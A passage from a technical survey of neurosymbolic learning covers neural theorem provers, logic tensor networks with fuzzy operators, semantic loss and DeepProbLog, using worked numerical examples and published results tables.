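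The prover can also fail to learn a rule. *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration* (2019) gives the example of proving that Emily has a sibling from the fact that she has a brother. The prover can use a template, or it can match "has a sibling" directly with "has a brother". Only the proof with the highest score affects training. If the random initial vectors give the direct match the higher score, the template's slots receive no gradient and the rule may never form. The paper's experiments confirmed that performance depends heavily on the initial vectors.

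### Results on four knowledge bases

Rocktäschel and Riedel compared their prover with ComplEx, a network that scores each possible fact from the vectors of its predicate and names, without any rules. They also tested a combined version, NTPλ, in which the prover and ComplEx share their vectors during training. ComplEx adds an auxiliary loss that brings the vectors of similar symbols together more quickly, but only the prover makes the final predictions.

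The Countries knowledge base contains 244 countries, 23 subregions, 5 regions and 1,158 facts about neighbours and locations. The task is to predict the regions of 20 test countries, and it comes in three versions that withhold more and more facts:

- S1 requires one inference about containment: a country lies in a subregion, and the subregion lies in a region.
- S2 also withholds the test countries' subregions, so the prover has to infer a country's region from its neighbours.
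- S3 also withholds the regions of many neighbours, so the prover may have to go through a neighbour's neighbour.

The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. The plain prover averaged 90.8 on S1, 87.4 on S2 and 56.7 on S3, while ComplEx averaged 99.4, 88.0 and 48.4. The prover's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.4 on S1 against 0.4 for ComplEx. NTPλ did significantly better than ComplEx on all three versions.

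NTPλ learned the rule needed for each version, with confidences of 0.90, 0.63 and 0.32. The S2 rule places a country in the same region as its neighbour. This is useful for prediction but not always true, since Egypt and Israel share a border but are in different regions.

The other three knowledge bases cover kinship terms among the Alyawarra people of central Australia (Kinship), relations between states (Nations) and medical concepts (UMLS). For each test fact, the system ranks the true statement among versions with a wrong name in one position. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of 1 divided by the true statement's rank, so a system that always ranks the true statement first scores 1.

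| MRR | ComplEx | Plain prover, 2017 | NTPλ, 2017 | Plain prover, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Nations | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| UMLS | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The last column comes from *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2019), which Rocktäschel and Riedel co-wrote. The paper reports that an incorrect evaluation function had inflated the 2017 results. The corrected table omits NTPλ and ComplEx, so it is unclear how those two compare on these data.

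Rocktäschel and Riedel concluded in 2017 that the prover beat ComplEx on three of the four knowledge bases. Even by the uncorrected figures, this is true only of NTPλ and depends on the measure. NTPλ had a higher MRR than ComplEx only on UMLS. On Kinship, it ranked the true statement first more often (76% against 70%) but had a slightly lower MRR. The plain prover, which lacks the auxiliary loss, did poorly, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning good vectors from unification alone.

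### Why the search explodes, and two remedies

Prolog can abandon a branch as soon as two symbols differ. In a neural theorem prover, nearly every match succeeds to some degree, so nearly every branch continues. With a knowledge base of only 1,000 facts (Freebase contains about 637 million), the first condition of a two-condition rule matches all 1,000, and each match gives the variable z a value. For each of these values, the second condition again matches all 1,000 facts, which makes 1,000,000 proof scores for a single rule. Only the highest score contributes to training.

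Greedy neural theorem provers (Minervini et al., 2019) look for the promising branches first. Similarity decreases with distance, so the fact that best matches a goal has the nearest vector, and fast search methods can find it without scoring every fact. Because the prover keeps only the maximum score, an exact search for the nearest fact loses nothing when a single fact proves the goal. For rules, the prover considers only those whose conclusions lie near the goal, a heuristic that could miss a good proof. One version also builds each template slot from a weighted mixture of known predicates, which reduces the number of parameters when there are few predicates.

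These savings made larger knowledge bases feasible. On FB122, a part of Freebase with 91,638 facts, the greedy prover reached an MRR of 0.678, compared with 0.641 for ComplEx and 0.702 for the best system that received 47 ready-made rules. Its gain over ComplEx came entirely from test facts that follow from such rules, where it scored 0.977 against 0.887. On the remaining facts it scored slightly lower, 0.313 against 0.329.

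Its explanations for WordNet illustrate soft matching. For the claim that Congo is part of Africa, the prover found a good proof, scoring 0.995, from the fact that Africa has Congo as a part, and another, scoring 0.787, from the fact that Congo is an instance of an African country. The second proof treats "African country" as if it were Africa, and "instance of" as if it meant "part of". Minervini and colleagues present it as a non-trivial explanation, which it is, but it is not a valid inference.

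The greedy prover can also use sentences as facts. In "London is located in the UK", for example, it treats the words between the two names as a new predicate. It computes the predicate's vector by averaging the vectors of those words and of the placeholders for the two names. An average ignores word order, so "X is located in Y" and "Y is located in X" get the same vector and match with similarity 1. Even a perfect score therefore does not guarantee that a step is valid.

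*Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020) describes conditional theorem provers, which replace the stored list of rules with a network that generates a few rules for each goal. In the simplest version, the network applies three learned linear functions to the vector of the goal's predicate, producing the predicate in the rule's conclusion and the predicates in its two conditions. On the Nations dataset, the conditional prover needed two rules per goal, while the original prover went through sixty.

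| | Plain prover, corrected | Greedy prover with mixture | Conditional prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries S1 | 90.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Countries S3 | 56.7 | 91.3 | 94.8 |
| Kinship, MRR | 0.35 | 0.759 | 0.764 |
| Nations, MRR | 0.61 | 0.645 | 0.709 |
| UMLS, MRR | 0.80 | 0.857 | 0.852 |

Minervini and colleagues also tested the conditional prover on CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships. The systems trained on chains of two or three relationships, or of up to four, and then had to work out chains of up to ten. Most competing neural models quickly lost accuracy as the chains grew longer, although LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, did surprisingly well. The conditional prover achieved the best results at the time and learned readable rules, such as that the child of a child is a grandchild.

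Fixed rules have even less authority in the conditional prover than in the original system. In the original, a person could write a rule and find it unchanged in the knowledge base, whereas in the conditional prover a trained network composes the rules when a goal arrives. Minervini and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can be hard to inspect in the network's parameters, and offer a version that keeps a fixed number of rules in a readable memory, though training still determines what those rules are.

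### The line since 2025

Recent work has mostly rebuilt soft unification on other foundations. In *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, Maene and De Raedt (2023) identified three properties that the neural theorem prover lacks: proofs without redundancy, well-defined scores, and gradients that reach more than a few parameters. The prover lacks the third because it uses the minimum and maximum, which in the grandpa example pass the whole gradient to the match between dadOf and fatherOf and none to the match between grandpaOf and grandfatherOf. Their system, DeepSoftLog, replaces the fuzzy scores with probabilities.

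In *Embeddings as Probabilistic Equivalence*, Maene and Tsamoura (2025) use the vectors to define probabilities over ways of grouping symbols that mean the same. Grouping ensures that if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c, which pairwise similarities do not guarantee. They report results up to 42% higher than those of the original, greedy and conditional provers and DeepSoftLog.

This gives the numbers a clear meaning, but it does not make the conclusions true. If the learned probability that "grandmother" and "grandfather" mean the same thing is 0.9, the grandfather rule still implies that Abe is a grandmother with probability at least 0.9.

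*DeepProofLog* (2025) instead uses a neural network to guide the proof search. At each step, the network assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, given the current goal. When there are too many goals to examine, the system learns by trial and error from sampled derivations.

Two papers present fully differentiable methods that reason forwards from the facts, deriving whatever follows. *SoftReason* (2026) applies this to questions about images and never converts the picture into definite symbols, so uncertainty in perception carries through the reasoning. It improved on earlier methods on KVQA, a test that combines pictures with background knowledge. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) criticises neural theorem provers because they have to learn their rule vectors and offer no way to construct them by analysis. It proves a constructive theorem about which logic programs its own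 operator can represent, but the theorem does not establish whether training will find the right program or preserve one that a person put in.

The original design is also still used, now to check language models. In *AGEL-Comp* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026), a language model proposes plans for an agent and a neural theorem prover verifies them. The paper calls the result a "provable guarantee" that a plan is valid with respect to the agent's learned model of the world. A differentiable similarity score cannot by itself provide that guarantee. If the vectors for "unlocked" and "locked" are close together, a plan that requires an unlocked door can score well when the door is locked. A guarantee would require exact matching at the final check, and even then it would extend only as far as the learned model is correct.

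## How do logic tensor networks and logical loss functions use rules to train a network?

Logic tensor networks compute a degree of truth for each rule from a neural network's current outputs, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise it. Unlike neural theorem provers, which treat the steps of a proof as matters of degree, they don't use proofs. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) introduced the design in *Logic Tensor Networks*, and Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020) extended it in a longer paper with the same title.

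### Real Logic

Designers write the rules in a language called Real Logic. It looks like first-order logic, but every symbol has a grounding in numbers:

- A constant, such as the name of a person or an image, becomes a vector or a larger array of numbers (a tensor). The numbers can be fixed, like the pixels of a photograph, or trainable.
- A variable becomes a list of examples, such as a batch of training images.
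- A predicate becomes a function, usually a neural network, that takes these numbers and outputs a truth value from 0 to 1.
- A formula becomes a computation graph, a chain of arithmetic operations that starts from the predicates' outputs and ends in a single truth value.

The usual arithmetic for the logical connectives is based on multiplication:

not a = 1 − a

a and b = a × b

a or b = a + b − a × b

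if a then b = 1 − a + a × b

The last line comes from reading "if a then b" as "not a, or b". When a and b are exactly 0 or 1, all four lines agree with the ordinary truth tables.

In the stop rule from the first section, the outputs red light 0.6, pedestrian 0.3 and stop 0.5 now count as fuzzy truth values:

red light or pedestrian = 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.72

rule = 1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.64

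### Two ways to make the rule truer

Training needs the slope of the rule's truth value with respect to each output. The slope for "stop" equals the truth value of the condition, 0.72, and the slope for the condition is −(1 − 0.5) = −0.5. Training therefore makes the rule truer by both raising "stop" and lowering the condition. Within the condition, it pushes the red light output down harder (slope −0.35) than the pedestrian output (−0.20).

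Suppose a small training step changes each output by a tenth of its slope. "Stop" rises to 0.57, "red light" falls to 0.565 and "pedestrian" falls to 0.28, which raises the rule's truth value from 0.64 to 0.71. The step moves the network toward stopping, but it also lowers the value for "red light" when the light may well be red.

Logic allows both corrections. If the condition holds, the car must stop, and if the car rightly does not stop, there can be no red light. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) considers it an advantage of the product operators that their slopes match these classical inferences. But the designers wrote the rule to govern driving, and a decision to drive on is not evidence about the colour of a traffic light. Labelled images of red lights can counteract the unwanted push towards not reporting them. Without such images, the network can give the rule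 a truth value of 1 by never reporting a red light or a pedestrian.

Real Logic's guarded quantifiers offer a partial remedy. They apply a formula only to examples that meet an exact condition, and no gradient flows through that condition. If labels show which images contain a red light or a pedestrian, designers can write "for all images with such a label, stop". Training can then satisfy the formula only by raising the truth value of "stop".

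### What "for all" means

The stop rule should hold for all images, so the system has to combine many truth values into one. Taking the minimum would be the strictest choice, but then only the worst example would affect training, and the worst example may simply have a wrong label. Logic tensor networks use a generalised mean of the errors instead:

for all = 1 − (average of (1 − truth value)^p)^(1/p)

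Suppose the rule is completely true in nine cases and completely false in one. The formula gives 0.90 for p = 1, 0.68 for p = 2 and 0.21 for p = 10. As p grows, the result approaches the lowest truth value among the ten cases, which is 0.

The designers choose p, and their choice affects the rule's meaning. Badreddine and colleagues note that with a low p, "for all" in effect means "for some", and with a higher p it means "for most". They usually train with p = 2, because a stricter setting makes training concentrate on outliers, and switch to p = 5 when they query the trained system. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026), an extension for sequences and graphs, lets designers set p separately for each dimension of the data. A rule can then allow for some exceptional videos but apply strictly to every moment within a video.

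"There exists" uses the same kind of mean, applied to the truth values. If one case in ten is true, the result is 0.10, 0.32 or 0.79 for the same three values of p. A high p is closer to the logical meaning of "there exists", but it can disrupt early training. The network's weights are still random then, and the cases that happen to have the highest truth values receive the largest gradients. Badreddine and colleagues got their most promising results by raising p gradually from 1 to 6.

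### Maximising satisfaction

The last step combines the truth values of all the formulas in the knowledge base, usually with the same mean as "for all", into one number called the satisfaction. Training minimises

loss = 1 − satisfaction

Logic tensor networks also express labelled examples as formulas, so ordinary training on labels is a special case of training on formulas. *LTNtorch* (Carraro, Serafini and Aiolli, 2024) gives a cats-and-dogs example whose knowledge base contains only two formulas, which state that every picture in the dog batch is a dog and that no picture in the cat batch is a dog. Each training step inserts a new batch of pictures into the formulas, computes the loss, and sends the gradients back through the logical operations to the network.

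This treats facts and rules the same way. If the labels have a truth value of 0.90 and the stop rule 0.64, the satisfaction at p = 2 is 0.74, and training can raise it by improving either. When the two conflict, training trades one off against the other.

Badreddine and colleagues applied a logic tensor network to a knowledge base about 14 people, their friendships, who smokes and who has cancer. It includes the rules that smokers have cancer and that friends of smokers smoke. The facts contradict both rules. For instance, person f smokes but does not have cancer. No solver could therefore make all the statements true together. The network reached a compromise by slightly altering the recorded facts about two people and only partly satisfying the rule about friends. It also inferred that the smokers in a group without medical records have cancer.

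Such compromises are useful when rules are only generalisations, as these are. If the stop rule were treated the same way, enough contrary driving data could outweigh it.

### Fuzzy operators that train badly

Multiplication is only one way to extend logic to fuzzy truth values. Some of the alternatives have a longer tradition:

- Gödel operators use the maximum: "a or b" is max(a, b), and "if a then b" is max(1 − a, b).
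- Łukasiewicz operators use capped sums: "a or b" is min(a + b, 1), and "if a then b" is min(1 − a + b, 1).
- The Goguen implication is the ratio b/a, or 1 if b is at least as large as a. It goes with the product version of "or".

They give different truth values and slopes for the same stop rule and the same three outputs:

| Operators | Condition | Rule | Slope for "stop" | Slope for the condition |
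|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.72 | −0.50 |
| Gödel | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 | −1 |
| Goguen | 0.72 | 0.69 | 1.39 | −0.96 |

In the Gödel row, the whole correction goes to "stop", as it should, but only because the network's output for "stop" is above 0.4. If that output had been 0.3, the maximum would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the whole correction would go to the red light. Training would then do nothing to raise the output for "stop", even though the network would be further from obeying the rule.

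Łukasiewicz operators have large flat regions where the gradient is zero. If the condition and "stop" both have a truth value of 0.5, the rule counts as completely true and provides no gradient, even though the network is undecided about both. When ten cases each have a truth value of 0.85, the Łukasiewicz version of "for all" is 0, again with no gradient. With the Goguen implication, the slope for "stop" can become very large when the condition is nearly false. For example, the slope is 100 when the condition is 0.01 and "stop" is 0.005.

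van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, studied a large collection of operators, both mathematically and in experiments with partly labelled data. They concluded that many, including some of the best known, are highly unsuitable for training. They also found a strong imbalance between the gradients that reach the condition of a rule and those that reach its conclusion.

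The stop rule can produce such an imbalance even with the product operators. On a picture of an empty road, the condition and "stop" might both have a truth value of 0.05. The slope is then 0.05 for "stop" and −0.95 for the condition. If most pictures show empty roads, the rule mostly lowers the outputs for red lights and pedestrians and does little to raise the output for "stop".

Van Krieken and colleagues designed a new family of sigmoidal implications to deal with this imbalance. The largest improvements in their experiments came from mixing operators that do not belong together in any standard fuzzy logic and no longer obey the usual logical laws. Badreddine and colleagues also depart from these laws, but only slightly. They shift truth values a little away from 0 and 1 before combining them, because the slope of a × b is zero when a and b are both 0. As a result, "true and a" no longer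 exactly equals a.

### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, objected that fuzzy arithmetic loses the precise meaning of a rule. Their alternative treats the network's outputs as probabilities of independent events and asks how likely it is that the rule holds:

semantic loss = −log(probability that the rule holds)

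The probability is the sum over all the truth assignments that satisfy the rule, a calculation called weighted model counting. For the stop rule, it is quicker to add up the assignments that break it. In all of them the car does not stop:

- red light, no pedestrian: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21
- pedestrian, no red light: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06
- both: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09

These add up to 0.36, so the rule holds with probability 0.64 and the loss is −log 0.64 ≈ 0.45. The probability equals the fuzzy truth value because each symbol occurs only once in the rule. Semantic loss therefore also pushes the red-light output down and "stop" up.

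The two approaches differ when a symbol occurs more than once. The statement "if red, then red" is true whatever the colour of the light, so semantic loss gives it probability 1 and a loss of 0. When the red-light output is 0.6, the product operators give the statement a value of 1 − 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. The fuzzy loss is therefore positive, and training would push the output towards 1, or towards 0 if it started from 0.4. Either way, the network would become more certain about the light because of a statement that contains no information about it.

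Xu and colleagues prove that two logically equivalent rules always have the same semantic loss. This mattered in practice. When they tried to express "exactly one label is correct" with fuzzy operators, one reasonable formulation always had a truth value of 1 and another stayed within 0.01 of it, so neither gave the network anything useful to learn from.

Semantic loss can require a lot of computation. A rule with n symbols has 2ⁿ truth assignments, so the method first compiles the rule into a circuit that shares computation across them. For some rules the circuit becomes too large. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) could use semantic loss on only one of its four tasks, handwritten digits, because compilation was intractable on the others. Fuzzy truth values need only one pass through the formula, so logic tensor networks can use full first-order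 rules.

### What rules buy in accuracy and data

The clearest benefit is that networks need fewer labels. Badreddine and colleagues trained a logic tensor network on pairs of handwritten numbers, with only the sum as a label. The rule is that the images show digits that add up to this sum. The comparison network had to predict the sum directly and was given no information about addition. DeepProbLog, which computes with probabilities instead of fuzzy values, was given the same information about addition as the logic tensor network.

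| Correct sums | Network without the rule | Logic tensor network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers, 30,000 examples | 95.95% | 98.04% | 97.20% |
| One-digit numbers, 3,000 examples | 70.59% | 93.49% | 92.18% |
| Two-digit numbers, 15,000 examples | 47.19% | 95.37% | 95.16% |
| Two-digit numbers, 1,500 examples | 2.07% | 88.21% | 87.21% |

The rule mattered most when examples were scarce or there were many possible sums. With 1,500 examples, the comparison network had to choose among 199 sums and saw each only a few times, while the logic tensor network only had to learn ten digits. The figures for both networks are averages of the best 10 of 15 runs. About one in five runs of the logic tensor network got stuck at the start, so a single training run may fail.

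Even a rule as simple as "exactly one label is correct" can help, as Xu and colleagues showed by applying it to pictures without labels. Outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three possible labels satisfy this rule with probability 0.51, and outputs of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 with probability 0.82. The loss is therefore lower when the network gives one label most of the probability, whichever label that is. With 100 labelled digits and the remaining pictures unlabelled, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. On pictures of clothing it rose from 69.5% to 86.7%.

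Most of the gain on digits does not depend on logic, since an older method that rewards confident predictions reached 96.3%. When every digit had a label, semantic loss made almost no difference (99.36% with it and 99.34% without), because a network that fits its labels already satisfies the rule.

Recent results also vary with the task. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested semantic loss with rules written by language models. Even with correct rules, the average gain in F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, was at most 0.02. On sudoku, one of the most tightly constrained tasks, the gain was between 0.11 and 0.15. Rinaldi and Serafini reviewed a decade of work on logic tensor networks. They found consistent improvements over training on data alone in image interpretation, where rules describe which objects can be parts of others. They also list uses in medicine and in recommendation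 systems, where rules make up for missing data about new customers.

### Testing whether a statement follows

After training, a user can ask for the truth value of a formula that was not in the knowledge base. Badreddine and colleagues trained a network to classify 200 crabs by colour and sex, using the rule that no crab is both blue and orange. During training, the truth value of "if a crab is blue, it is not orange" rose, and the truth value of "every blue crab is male" fell.

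A statement follows logically from a set of rules only if it is true in every interpretation that satisfies them, so a high truth value in one trained network does not show that it follows. Badreddine and colleagues adapt this definition to fuzzy values by choosing a threshold, such as 0.95. They count a statement as a consequence if its truth value reaches the threshold for every setting of the weights at which the satisfaction of the knowledge base also reaches it.

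Nobody can examine every setting, and training a few networks is a poor substitute. Suppose the knowledge base contains only "A or B". A does not follow, since B alone could be true. If A and B have truth values a and b, "A or B" has the truth value a + b − a × b, and when a and b both start at 0, training raises them equally until both are 1. Badreddine and colleagues ran the optimisation ten times and got this result every time, which would wrongly suggest that A follows.

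They therefore use refutation, a deliberate search for a counterexample. The search minimises

truth value of A + penalty if the satisfaction falls below 0.95

At first the penalty dominates, and the truth values of A and B both rise. Once "A or B" is true enough, the search can lower A as long as B stays high. It ends with A = 0 and B = 1, which refutes the claim that A follows from "A or B".

Anyone can check a counterexample that the search finds by calculating the truth values. If the search finds none, the method assumes that the statement follows, but gradient descent may have missed one, so the method is not sound.

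The threshold also weakens the logic. If A and "if A then B" both have a truth value of 0.95, the product operators give B a value of only about 0.947. B falls below the threshold, so by this definition it does not follow from the two premises, even though inferring B from them is one of the most basic steps in logic.

### Why a satisfied objective does not protect the next input

Training measures satisfaction on the training examples, but this value is a poor guide to how often the network breaks a rule. With p = 2, a rule that is completely false for one example in 10,000 and true for the rest has a truth value of 0.99. Badreddine and colleagues, by contrast, trained a flower classifier that made almost no mistakes but had a satisfaction only a little above 0.8, because it was not fully confident in its correct answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes the similar point that a semantic loss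 of 0.31 does not show whether a network's compliance is good or bad for the data at hand.

A network can also satisfy a rule without learning the intended concept. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) trained digit classifiers with rules about rotated images, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. In 100% of cases, the network trained with semantic loss satisfied the rule that certain rotated images are not a 9. But it did this by spreading the probability over the other nine digits rather than identifying the right one. Logic tensor networks had the same problem.

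The loss applies only during training, so a network can still break the rule on new inputs. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens in two experiments. In the first, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a small grid with some connections missing, and the rule required its output to be an unbroken path between those points. In the second, a network had to predict how people would rank four types of sushi from their ranking of six others, and the rule required a proper ranking in which each type has exactly one place.

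| Test results | Outputs that break the rule | Completely correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Paths, ordinary training | 93.0% | 5.6% |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 30.1% | 28.5% |
| Rankings, ordinary training | 97.3% | 1.0% |
| Rankings, with semantic loss | 44.7% | 13.6% |

Semantic loss greatly reduced the violations, but nearly a third of the paths and almost half of the rankings still broke the rule. Xu and colleagues chose difficult rules, small networks and few examples, so the figures are not typical of every application, but they show that a network can train on an exact statement of a rule and still break it often.

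Giving the rule more weight can lower violations, but it may reduce accuracy elsewhere. *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) trained networks on noisy data to continue records of processes such as hospital treatment. A logical loss kept compliance close to perfect over a wide range of weights. But on hospital records with 10% noise, the similarity between the generated and original records fell from 73.9% to 52.2% when the logical loss received nearly all the weight.

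*Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness, reports that more computation at the time of use does not close the gap either, and that purely neural solvers still violate constraints on inputs unlike their training data. It proposes that benchmarks publish violation rates alongside accuracy.

Some systems use the rules again when the network makes predictions. In the addition experiments, for example, the trained network read the digits and ordinary arithmetic added them. DomiKnowS, one of the frameworks that Sinha and colleagues compare, can train a network with a logical loss and then pass its outputs to an optimisation solver, which returns the best-scoring answer that satisfies the constraints. Any guarantee that the answer satisfies the constraints comes from this solver, and it would hold even if the network had trained without the rules.

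## How can a fixed logic program train the network that feeds it?

Unlike a logical loss, which applies only during training, DeepProbLog keeps the rules in the system permanently, as a logic program that computes every answer. The network supplies probabilities for the program's symbols, the program turns them into the probability of an answer, and the gradient of that probability trains the network. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced the language as an extension of ProbLog, a version of Prolog in which facts can have probabilities. NeurASP does much the same with answer set programs, another family of logic programs.

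### From uncertain facts to the probability of an answer

The burglar alarm example from the first section becomes a ProbLog program if each fact gets a probability: burglary 0.1, earthquake 0.2, and Mary hears the alarm 0.5. The rules stay as they were. ProbLog treats the facts as independent, so the probability of any combination is a product. Mary calls in three of the eight combinations:

- burglary, no earthquake, Mary hears the alarm: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04
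- earthquake, no burglary, Mary hears the alarm: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09
- both, and Mary hears the alarm: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01

She therefore calls with probability 0.14. This is weighted model counting, the calculation that semantic loss uses to score a rule.

DeepProbLog adds neural predicates, whose probabilities come from a network instead of from the programmer. In digit addition, the neural predicate digit(x, n) means that image x shows the digit n. For every image, the network outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1. The program needs only one rule:

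if digit(x, a) and digit(y, b) and z = a + b, then addition(x, y, z)

Suppose the network reads the first image as 1 with probability 0.8 and as 7 with probability 0.2. It reads the second as 2 with probability 0.9 and as 3 with probability 0.1. The program derives four possible sums:

| Reading | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
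| 7 and 2 | 9 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| 7 and 3 | 10 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

The training label is 3, so the loss is −log 0.72 ≈ 0.33. This probability has a slope of 0.9 with respect to "the first image is a 1" and 0.8 with respect to "the second image is a 2". Training raises both outputs, and since each image's probabilities add up to 1, the outputs for 7 and 3 fall. In this case the sum is as informative as separate labels of 1 and 2, because those labels would give the same loss, −log 0.8 − log 0.9 = −log 0.72.

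Several readings of the images usually fit the label. Manhaeve, Marra and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI = Neural + Logical + Probabilistic AI*, work through a pair of images whose digits sum to 1. The reading "0 and 1" has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and "1 and 0" has 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the sum is 1 with probability 0.50. For the first image, this total rises with a slope of 0.6 in the probability of a 0 and 0.2 in the probability of a 1. Training therefore favours the reading the network already finds more likely, which can entrench a misreading that fits the sums.

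The program computes these slopes along with the probabilities. Every intermediate result is a pair (p, ∇p), a probability and its gradient, and two rules of calculus combine the pairs:

(p₁, ∇p₁) + (p₂, ∇p₂) = (p₁ + p₂, ∇p₁ + ∇p₂)

(p₁, ∇p₁) × (p₂, ∇p₂) = (p₁p₂, p₂∇p₁ + p₁∇p₂)

The result is the derivative of the answer's probability with respect to each network output. Ordinary backpropagation then uses these derivatives to compute the gradients for the network's weights, so the logic program needs no information about the network's internal structure.

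Counting all the readings can also change the answer. In the pipeline example with only the digits 1 and 2, a program that receives only the most probable digits returns a sum of 2, which has probability 0.42. DeepProbLog adds the probabilities of both readings that give 3, gets 0.46 and returns 3.

### The first experiments

In 2018, Manhaeve and colleagues trained a small network, with about 44,000 parameters, on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. They compared it with a convolutional network, the standard kind for images, that had to choose directly among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and reached a higher score. The 2022 chapter gives the accuracies:

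| Training examples | Network alone | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.46% | 97.20% |
| 3,000 | 78.32% | 92.18% |
| 300 | 23.64% | 67.19% |

With 300 examples, DeepProbLog's accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. After Manhaeve and colleagues trained the digit reader on one-digit numbers, a small change to the program let it work on three-digit numbers, which the convolutional network could not handle.

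In a further experiment, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random numbers. With 60% of the labels replaced, DeepProbLog still got 92.90% of the test sums right, while the network alone dropped to 52.67%. When the researchers added a rule that a label may be noise, with a trainable probability, accuracy rose to 94.12%, and the system estimated the share of noisy labels at 0.618.

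### What the program controls

In digit addition, training changes only the network's weights. The network has no output for the sum, so its outputs cannot conflict with the program's arithmetic. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) describes this as using rules as definitions rather than constraints.

The stop rule shows the difference. As a constraint, it relates three network outputs (red light 0.6, pedestrian 0.3, stop 0.5), and the previous section calculated that it holds with probability 0.64. As a definition, it replaces the third output:

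if red light, then stop

if pedestrian, then stop

The program now derives "stop" with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. The car stops whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, so the rule holds with probability 1 whatever the weights are. The definition is also stricter than the original rule, because a logic program treats whatever it can't derive as false. If there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, "stop" is false.

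The rule determines the probability of "stop", but the designers have to choose and defend the threshold at which the car brakes. If the car brakes whenever "stop" is more likely than not, it brakes at 0.72. With red light at 0.2 and pedestrian at 0.3, the program derives 0.44 and the car drives on.

Derkinderen and colleagues measured what definitions contribute to accuracy. Their software, DeepLog, can run the same rule either as part of the system or only in the loss, with everything else unchanged. These are the median accuracies on digit addition:

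| Length of each number | Program computes the sum | Rule only in the loss | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 97.9% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| 2 digits | 95.6% | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| 3 digits | 94.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 4 digits | 91.8% | 0.04% | 0.0% |

The network only has to recognise digits when the program does the adding, but it has to learn addition itself when the rule is in the loss. Derkinderen and colleagues present the experiments as a demonstration of their software, not a conclusive comparison. They did not tune the weight of the logical loss, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 90 points.

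DeepProbLog lets training change parts of the program, as it did with the noise probability above. Programmers can also leave gaps in a program for networks to fill. In one of the 2018 experiments, the program specified a sorting procedure except for the decision whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 perfectly. But because the swap decision was learned, the program alone did not guarantee correct sorting. The authority of DeepProbLog's rules therefore has to be judged one rule at a time. Even a fixed rule can receive symbols with the wrong meanings, since training on sums does not check the individual digits.

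### Why exact counting is expensive

The number of readings grows quickly with the length of the numbers. Two digits can sum to 13 in 6 ways, and two two-digit numbers can sum to 135 in 64 ways (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022, *A-NeSI*). Each additional digit multiplies the possibilities by about 10, so a single sum of two 15-digit numbers can have around 10¹⁵ readings.

DeepProbLog avoids listing them one by one. It first finds the rule instances that matter for the question and rewrites them as one propositional formula. A compiler then converts the formula into a form in which probabilities can be added and multiplied. For example, if a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, the compiler rewrites "burglary or earthquake" as "burglary, or earthquake without burglary", which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Adding the two original probabilities would give 0.30,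 which is too high because it counts the case of both twice. The compiler also makes sure that parts joined by "and" share no symbols, so that their probabilities can be multiplied. Replacing every "or" with addition and every "and" with multiplication then produces an arithmetic circuit.

Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size. Training can reuse the circuit with new probabilities at every step, so the system compiles once and evaluates often (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024, *KLay*). Compilation is the difficult step because exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. No known method does this counting efficiently in all cases, and the circuit can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

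Gradients are no easier to compute in general. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves several intractability results for them, but also shows that estimating them becomes tractable during training.

### Running the same circuits faster

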